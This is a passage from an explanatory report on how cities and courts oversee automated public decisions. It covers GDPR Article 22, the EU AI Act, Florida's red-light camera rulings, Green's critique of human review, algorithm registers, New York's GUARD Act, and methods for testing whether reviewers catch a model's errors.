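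Even a decision based on fixed rules needs safeguards. Dutch agencies may decide about money without hearing the person first, but only if a successful objection can completely undo the harm. The authority concludes that an automated system must detect when a large or unexpected bill could force someone into steps they can't reverse, and pass such cases to an official. A driver with little money whose scan-car fines grow to about €1,000 in three weeks could be such a case.

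### What an explanation must contain

The CJEU ruled on explanations of automated decisions in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so she had particular reason to ask how the assessment worked.

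The firm has to describe the procedure it actually applied so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, so Trelleborg could not explain a refusal of financial aid by giving the applicant its 136,000 lines of code.

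Suppose a city gives housing help to anyone with at least 20 points, and a tenant has 18. The city could tell her that it recorded one move in the past year, and that a second would have given her three more points. If she did move twice, she can correct the record. The city can produce such an explanation even for a model as complicated as Rotterdam's, by changing one fact and running the model again. But the explanation does not tell her why moves should count for so much, and it could encourage people to report moves they did not make.

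An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A national law can't give trade secrets priority in every case. If Houston were in the EU and had fired teachers automatically for low scores, the supplier could not have withheld its formula just by calling it a secret.

This right to an explanation belongs to people affected by automated decisions. If a city shows that an official really made the decision, the resident may have to rely on other rules, such as the duty in administrative law to give reasons.

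### Tests of meaningful intervention

The Dutch authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a consultation draft from March 2025, offers organisations practical questions about the reviewers, the technology, the working process and who stays responsible. The draft is not a checklist, and it sets no minimum time per case, because a minor decision needs less time than one that could take away someone's income.

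Reviewers should be able to consider facts that the algorithm leaves out, because a decision may still count as solely automated if they can only weigh the data it has already used. In the draft's example, an algorithm might treat a blank address field as suspicious although the person has a protected address. A reviewer can find this out only if she is allowed to ask for more information. The draft also warns that such requests can burden the person.

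Small design choices can influence a reviewer. A risk score in red may suggest that someone has committed fraud. If a list is sorted alphabetically by city, a person in Amsterdam may be more likely to face further investigation than one in Zoetermeer. To keep reviewers from trusting the selection blindly, an organisation can add randomly chosen cases that the algorithm did not select. This only works if the reviewers can't tell which cases those are.

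The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, suggests counting how often reviewers override the system, but only as a starting point for further investigation. A better test is to plant wrong outputs and see whether reviewers notice them. If an office plants 20 wrong flags and its reviewers reject eight, the result shows directly that they miss many errors, which an override rate can't show. With only 20 cases, however, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The planted errors must be ones that a reviewer could discover from the file, and the office has to remove them before they affect anyone.

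Monitoring can backfire if it makes reviewers afraid to disagree. This happened in Poland, where clerks learned from a handbook that the system recorded every change. The draft therefore recommends giving reviewers feedback without punishing them for mistakes and keeping ultimate responsibility with the organisation.

Many of these suggestions are sensible, but it is unclear how many a city must follow for a court to call its review meaningful. *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that several consultation respondents asked about the document's legal status. The authority published a final version in July 2025. In *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), it says the guidance does not settle when an outcome is a "decision" or when it affects someone significantly.

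#### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, is more sceptical about what human oversight can achieve. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists 12 mistaken assumptions about it.

People assume that an automated system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. A benefits system can hand over an unusual case only if someone has programmed it to recognise the problem, for example that an applicant's declared income conflicts with the records.

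Another seven concern how people and systems work together. Organisations assume that:

- automation does not influence people's judgment
- a decision is not automated if a person supervises it
- staff have the authority to disagree
- staff have a workable way to override the system
- people and machines do better together
- explanations improve oversight
- oversight can make up for a poor system

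The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression. They chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. An explanation that helps a resident challenge a decision could therefore also make an official more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

The last three assumptions are that the people in charge of oversight know what to do, can do it and intend to protect those affected. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why intentions matter. It compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent out debt notices. Staff could in theory override the system, but their targets rewarded the number of notices rather than accuracy, and many staff processed notices without reviewing them properly.

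The EDPS recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. An organisation would then design its oversight as if the system operated by itself. The EDPS does not offer this as an interpretation of the law, so a resident could not win a case with it. It would still be a good rule for cities, because they would have to find out whether their officials affect decisions before relying on them to catch mistakes.

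### The AI Act's different line

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems according to their use, and many of its rules apply whether or not an official makes the final decision. The city uses it lists as high-risk include assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits, reducing or reclaiming those benefits, assigning pupils to schools, and some uses by police. Issuing ordinary parking fines is not on the list.

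The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Software like Trelleborg's, which decides cases without an official by applying fixed rules to income and expenses, may therefore fall outside the Act, but Article 22 can still apply to its decisions. A city that replaced such software with a machine-learning model would probably come under the Act even if an official approved every result.

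Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must do one of four things:

- carry out a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents
- improve something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- detect departures from earlier decisions, without replacing a person's assessment or influencing it without proper review
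- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating documents

The supplier makes this judgment itself and must document it. "Materially influence" raises the same problem as "draws strongly", because a supplier can't know before officials use its product how much they will rely on it. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so the rules still cover a model that scores benefit applicants by their risk of fraud, even if an official makes the decision.

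Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Detroit's settlement with Williams includes a similar rule.

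Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A city could therefore break the law by giving reviewers no authority, even if the supplier had built in a well-designed override. The organisation must also tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

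Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision based on a listed high-risk system's output, with a few exceptions. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that an official made using the system's output, so it could help people who lose the GDPR's extra protection because a human took part in the decision.

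Amendments to the Act in 2026 gave cities more time to prepare by moving the rules for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same list, so residents probably can't rely on it before then. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make the systems they already used comply.

### Changes to Article 22 in the EU and the United Kingdom

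In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22. The new text would state when an organisation may automate a decision, rather than begin with a person's right not to be subject to an automated one. It would also make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would matter less to cities, because the exception for decisions authorised by law would remain. The existing text applies until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt a new one.

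The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22. Organisations may now automate significant decisions more freely, as long as they give the person information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, which a council that assesses care needs will often hold.

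The British act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Because a British council can now automate more decisions openly, it has less reason to add a token reviewer just to make a decision legal. But it could still add one to avoid the safeguards for solely automated decisions, so a resident may have to argue about how much the reviewer did.

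### What a click means in Florida

American courts have dealt with a similar question under very different law. Florida lets cities use cameras to catch drivers who run red lights, but only a trained officer may issue the ticket. The city of Hollywood hired a company, American Traffic Solutions, to review the recordings. The company sent the city only those it thought showed an offence. An officer looked at them and clicked "Accept", and the company printed and posted a notice. If the driver did not respond, the company issued a ticket that the officer never saw, with the officer's computer-generated signature on it.

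In *City of Hollywood v. Eric Arem* (2014), a Florida District Court of Appeal held that this ticket was void. The judges reasoned that the company decided which cases the officer could see and that she merely acquiesced in its decision. They objected both to her approval by click and to the company's earlier selection of cases. Even if an officer had carefully studied every recording she received, the company could still have withheld others at its discretion.

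Another city, Aventura, used the same company but gave it written guidelines and told it to send police anything doubtful. Each month the company sent police about 5,000 recordings and set aside about 3,000, giving reasons that a sergeant could check. Officers approved only 65% to 70% of the recordings they received. In 2016 a different appeal court upheld a ticket from this programme. According to *State Ex Rel. City of Aventura v. Jimenez*, the officer carried out a full, professional review and did "not merely acquiesce" in the company's choice.

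Florida's supreme court agreed in 2018 and rejected the conflicting parts of the Hollywood ruling. A company may sort recordings under a city's written guidelines, as long as a trained officer then decides whether there is enough evidence for a ticket. The officer's click can therefore count as the city's decision if the officer has actually reviewed the evidence.

In this case, the approval rate was unusually useful evidence that officers weren't accepting every recording, since they rejected about a third of those they saw. But it doesn't show whether they were right to approve the rest or how carefully they looked at any one recording, so a driver who wants to contest a ticket still needs to see the video.

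The court saw no problem with some offenders escaping because the company had set their recordings aside. It compared the driver's complaint to that of a speeder who objects that the police did not stop others. That comparison works for fines because drivers whose recordings are set aside are not harmed, but it would not work if a city used a contractor or a model to choose which families an official considers for housing help, since the families left out would lose the chance of getting it.

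## What cities do to oversee their models

Courts usually rule on a ticket or a refusal after it has done its harm. A city can act earlier by testing a model before staff use it, telling residents about it, setting up an office to inspect it and watching how officials respond to its output. But many governments rely mainly on the official who handles the case for oversight.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

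Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They include 23 laws and bills and eight pieces of official guidance. The other ten are manuals, policies and court rulings about risk scores in American criminal justice and child protection. Green found three approaches to oversight in these documents and objects to each.

| What the policy does | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
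|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made solely by software | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | An agency can escape the restriction by adding a token reviewer |
| Stresses that officials can depart from the output | 14 | Allegheny County's guidance on its child-protection score | People often override a model in the wrong cases |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on face recognition | No policy defines the word, and explanations do not reliably help reviewers |

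Green's first general objection is that people can't do what these policies require of them. Experiments on automation bias and selective adherence support this. Agencies also typically adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to notice when it is wrong, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live face-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

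The second objection is that human review makes a poor tool look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge "would have imposed the same sentence regardless" of the score. But a court has no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if the score does change sentences, somebody has to find out whether the changes are improvements.

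Human review also lets an agency take credit for a tool and shift the blame to others. Austria's public employment service praised its model as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people objected. After Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit, all three companies behind the face-recognition system blamed the people who had used it.

Writing in 2022, Green knew of one study, from Allegheny County, in which staff corrected many of a model's errors. The later trial in Colorado also found some benefit for children when social workers could see a score and were free to ignore it. The claim that human review does not work is therefore too strong. But the Colorado county found out that its arrangement helped only by testing it, and Green wants every agency to run such tests.

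#### Evidence first, then a vote

Green proposes two stages for high-stakes uses. In the first, the agency writes a report that justifies the tool. The agency must show that the use does not cross a "red line", which for Green includes any use of face recognition by the police. It must also consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can do most of the deciding. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases they should too, unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them.

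If an agency plans to have officials oversee an algorithm, it must also show that they can do so. Green suggests testing this oversight first with members of the public, who are cheap and quick to recruit, and then with the officials who would use the algorithm. The agency also needs a plan to monitor the algorithm afterwards, for example by checking whether staff override it more often for one racial group than another.

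In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the tool. Green's local model is a 2018 surveillance technology ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A department that wants such technology must report on its uses, impacts and governance to the city council, which discusses the report at a public meeting and then votes.

### The price of approval in advance

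Amsterdam did much of this for Smart Check, its welfare-fraud model, and spent more than €500,000. The city corrected a bias in the model, but the live pilot then showed bias in the opposite direction. So an agency's report can be honest and thorough and still be wrong. A city that adopts Green's procedure could make each approval temporary and have the council vote again once it has results from real cases.

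Delay can also harm people, depending on what the city does in the meantime. A year of hearings leaves children less safe if a score would help social workers protect them, but it spares people from a model that would wrongly accuse them of fraud. The agency doesn't know whether a model would help or harm until it runs a test, so a small trial with a fixed end date may be a better first step than a vote on permanent use.

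Small cities would struggle most. Kingsland, where the city manager often does a lawyer's work, could hardly run laboratory experiments on its staff. A state could test widely used products for all its towns, but the results might not apply everywhere, because clerks with seven minutes per case may respond to a score differently from clerks with half an hour.

A vote also doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the tool. Kingsland's council passed its data-centre ordinance without knowing that ChatGPT had written most of it. Even a well-informed majority could approve a model whose mistakes mainly affect people who rarely vote or attend meetings. Green acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to get strong public participation in such decisions.

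### Why cities still need someone to review individual cases

A council approves a model for thousands of cases, and one of them may differ in a way nobody foresaw. Allegheny's screeners corrected for database errors that the county had not noticed when it introduced its tool. A caseworker can also act the same day, whereas a council may need months. If she meets the resident, she can hear facts missing from the file.

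Some decisions also involve more than a prediction. A bail judge, for example, may consider that a defendant has a child to look after. Green accepts that such decisions need individual judgment and does not want cities to remove reviewers. The dispute is over whether a city may rely on review without evidence that it works.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) are more confident in human oversight. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, they write that it improves outcomes, limits bias and adds context that a system lacks. They cite Green's article for this, although Green mostly argues the opposite about reviewing individual cases. However, they define oversight more broadly, to include letting people who receive benefits influence whether an agency adopts a system at all. They and Green largely agree on that point.

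### What residents can learn from a register

A public register lists the algorithms a city uses. Staff enter each system's purpose, its data and the people responsible for it, and residents get a description and a contact for questions. Amsterdam set out to let residents learn about its systems and comment on them, according to The GovLab's *Accountability and Oversight of AI in the Local Public Sector* (2022). Helsinki's register includes a parking chatbot, a rental-housing chatbot and a library assistant.

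*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined how much people can learn from one entry in an unnamed Dutch city's register. The register listed 18 systems in use and two retired ones. The entry was for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies rules that people have written from the law, and does not learn from past cases. The researchers worked with four city employees, two members of an ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations. Six of the eight spent three hours adding to a map of the system and marking what they could not work out from the register.

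According to the entry, Avola only supports the caseworker, who makes the final decision. The entry also lists the data, the relevant laws and the ways to complain, but it does not describe the conditions in which the caseworker decides. One participant pointed out that the caseworker might have little time, or might have to justify to quality-control staff any departure from Avola's recommendation. Two cities could publish the same sentence saying that a caseworker makes the final decision, even if caseworkers in one of them almost never disagreed with the software.

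The city had also assessed Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but the register recorded only that it had done so ("Yes") and omitted the findings. The researchers obtained the fundamental-rights assessment and found no evidence of a rights violation. The people who completed it had to state how they measured errors, and they replied that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached". An error rate may well be low, but a city can't know that without measuring it. The city may also handle complaints one at a time without looking for a common cause.

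De Troya and colleagues found that specialists could not assess Avola from its register entry. The researchers did not watch caseworkers or re-examine their decisions, so the study does not show that Avola led anyone to lose benefits. A member of the ombudsman's staff said that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". Rotterdam's court of audit made a similar complaint in 2024, concluding that it was unclear whom that city's register was for.

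Registers can still be useful inside city hall, because staff have to identify their systems and consider the risks before they can fill in the form. They would be more useful to outsiders if cities attached the full assessments and reported how many cases each official handles and how often officials depart from a system's output. Cities also have to keep the entries up to date, which Amsterdam did not do for Smart Check.

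A resident also can't learn from a register whether a system affected her own case. Helsinki addressed this in guidance on 27 October 2026, which requires city services to disclose their use of AI whenever it affects the service a customer receives or the handling of their case, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026). A resident who reads the notice can look up the system in the register and ask a specific question.

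### New York's office of algorithmic accountability

An oversight office can demand information that a city department would not put in a register. In November 2025 New York's council unanimously passed the GUARD Act, short for Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure. The package consists of three bills, which the New York City Council describes as follows:

- Intro 199 creates an office to audit and monitor the algorithmic tools of city agencies and investigate complaints from the public.
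- Intro 926 requires citywide standards for fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation.
- Intro 1024 makes the office publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before agencies deployed them.

The first bill also requires the office to run a public platform where people can ask questions about a particular tool, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). A tenant who suspects the Homebase questionnaire treated her unfairly could then complain somewhere other than Homebase.

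New York City had tried to regulate its algorithms several times before. City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* describes a task force, launched in 2018, that took almost a year to hold a public meeting and 18 months to produce a report. On its advice, Mayor Bill de Blasio created a post for an algorithms officer. The next mayor, Eric Adams, cut the post in 2022 and gave its duties to the new Office of Technology and Innovation. In 2023 that office published an AI Action Plan with 37 goals. It later said it had "addressed" 35 of them, but it was unclear which ones it had completed. Agencies did not have to follow the plan's guidance.

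The Adams administration opposed the new office. At a council hearing in October 2024, its representative Alex Foard argued that the bill could "unintentionally dismantle" the administration's work on a risk assessment for AI projects. Foard also warned that the office would take over some duties of the city's human rights commission, according to citymeetings.nyc's *feedback on introduction 199 office of algorithmic data integrity* (2024). In April 2026, state auditors found that the risk assessment was still in development.

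The auditors were following up on three recommendations from a 2023 report, each of which the city had only partly carried out. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or its procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. The auditors also criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools. The police department lists three tools in the latest inventory, New York City's *LL35* (2026), and an outsider can't tell whether it has others.

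The new office, which the city had to create by June 2026, could change this, but there is no sign yet that it is working. At the end of August, Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration had budgeted for six posts and said the office was moving ahead, but had announced nothing more about its work or plans, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

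If one person needed four weeks to assess a tool, six people would need more than a year to assess the 86 tools in the inventory. They could get to riskier tools sooner by leaving the captioning software until last. John Paul Farmer, the city's former chief technology officer, has asked whether the reviews will be fast enough for agencies and flexible enough for low-risk uses. Slow reviews could lead staff to avoid reporting tools, but an office that rushes might approve tools on the supplier's word.

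The law also largely lets the office decide what its reviews cover. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a civil-liberties group, told the council that the bills lacked specific audit criteria. The office could check that an agency has written a policy on human review without testing whether reviewers notice errors. The published list might also omit some of the most important tools, because it covers systems that the office assessed before deployment. New York, for example, has used a model to rank child-protection investigations since 2018.

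### Time, information and authority for reviewers

An office that wants to improve human review has plenty of advice but little proof of what works. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban developed their recommendations with help from a workshop of officials, lawyers, technical experts, advocates and people who receive public benefits. The first is not to use an algorithm if it doesn't suit the task. The others cover who takes part and when, which form of review suits the task, how much staff time and money the review gets, what reviewers see on their screens and how agencies train them.

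They emphasise that people should take part from the design stage until the agency retires the system. A caseworker who joins only at the end can correct one family's result but can't change a question on the form that confuses every family. A benefits recipient who tries the form during its design might notice the problem before it harms anyone.

The advice on resources is the easiest to turn into a budget. Suppose a city receives 12,000 benefit applications a year and wants an official to spend ten minutes reviewing each result. The reviews would take 2,000 hours a year, which is more than one full-time job. If the city bought the system to eliminate that job, it must give up part of the saving or review fewer cases. It could review every refusal and only a sample of approvals, since a wrong refusal can leave a family without money for rent.

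Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that existing research does not show which review techniques work best for public benefits, or what training reviewers need. They therefore advise agencies to monitor whatever techniques and training they adopt. A city could follow all of their advice, with trained reviewers, clear screens and enough time, and still not know whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

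The United Nations gives similar advice in its *Toolbox for People-Centred Smart Cities in the AI Era*, which two of its agencies launched in Barcelona on 4 November 2026. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that the toolbox advises cities to define the public problem before choosing a technology. It also recommends that officials understand a system well enough to question it, and have the time and authority to depart from its output. Under its proposed "traffic light" approach, tasks such as transcription should have light safeguards, while housing, welfare and other high-impact uses should have human rights assessments, independent reviews and consultation with the people affected.

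The traffic-light rating would help a small office decide where to start, but the colour has to depend on what staff do with the output. Transcribing a council meeting is low-risk, while transcribing a social worker's visit can put a false warning about suicide into someone's care record.

### How a city could test its reviewers

To find out whether its officials improve on a model, a city can hide the model's output from them in a random sample of cases, record their own views before they see the output, plant errors in the output, and publish the results together with the results of appeals.

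Suppose the invented benefits office collects 300 flagged files and divides them at random into three groups of 100. Each group includes files from every official, and officials do not know in advance which files have flags.

| What the official sees | Files investigated |
|---|---|
| The flag from the start | 70 |
| No flag | 40 |
| The flag, after recording a first view | 40 at first, 55 in the end |

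If officials record their own view before seeing the flag, the flag adds 15 investigations per 100 flagged files, compared with 30 in normal working conditions. The city needs to test both conditions, because asking officials for a first view may itself change how much the flag influences them. It also needs to include unflagged files, since officials may overlook problems in those.

These figures measure how much the flag influences officials but not whether it helps them. To find out, a second official who does not know about the flags could re-examine a sample from each group. If most of the extra investigations were justified, the flag is useful. If most were needless, the city could ask for a first view in every case or drop the flag.

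The office can then add flags to some files that clearly need no investigation and remove them from others that do. This tests whether officials follow bad advice and whether they notice cases that should have been flagged. Officials should know that the office does this, but not in which files. A supervisor has to correct each planted error before it affects anyone. The test should exclude some cases, such as allegations that the law requires an agency to investigate.

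Agencies have tried parts of this test, though mostly at the level of a county or a country.

| Part of the test | Who has tried something like it | What they did not do |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the output at random | A court in Dane County, child-protection teams in Colorado, Swiss job centres | Plant errors |
| Record a first view | Job centres in Fribourg | Compare with caseworkers who saw the prediction from the start |
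| Plant errors | Allegheny County, by accident, when its database produced wrong scores | Choose the errors or correct them before staff acted |
| Publish overrides and appeals | Poland's ministry counted overrides, and the Dutch data protection authority estimated successful objections to scan-car fines | Report both for the same decisions |

None of these agencies combined all four parts. Laboratory experiments cited by Green support the second part, since people used algorithms better after making a preliminary decision. City officials with a full caseload might instead enter a hasty preliminary decision just to reach the next screen. The office could check for this by comparing the preliminary decisions with decisions in the group that never sees the flag.

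The staff time can be modest. At three minutes each, 100 first views take five hours, and re-examining 60 files for half an hour each takes another 30. Designing the test and changing the software would cost more, so a city should ask for the ability to hide and log outputs when it buys the system.

A small office's main problem is having too few cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of files investigated from 40% to 70%, it needs about 40 flagged files with the flag visible and 40 with it hidden. For a rise from 40% to 50%, it needs about 390 of each. An office that flags 100 files a year would need almost eight years to collect that many, and would probably have replaced the model by then. Eight such towns using the same product could collect enough files in one year, but their average could conceal one office where staff follow every flag.

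The city should publish the results even if they are embarrassing. It should report overrides alongside what officials decided without the flag, because an override rate alone can mislead. Appeals help the city find mistakes that residents noticed, and the re-examined sample helps it find some of the others. In a small town, the office may have to combine several years' figures so that nobody can identify a family from them.

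Before the test starts, the office should also write down what result would make it change or drop the model. Otherwise a manager who has already paid for the system could find a reason in almost any result to keep it.
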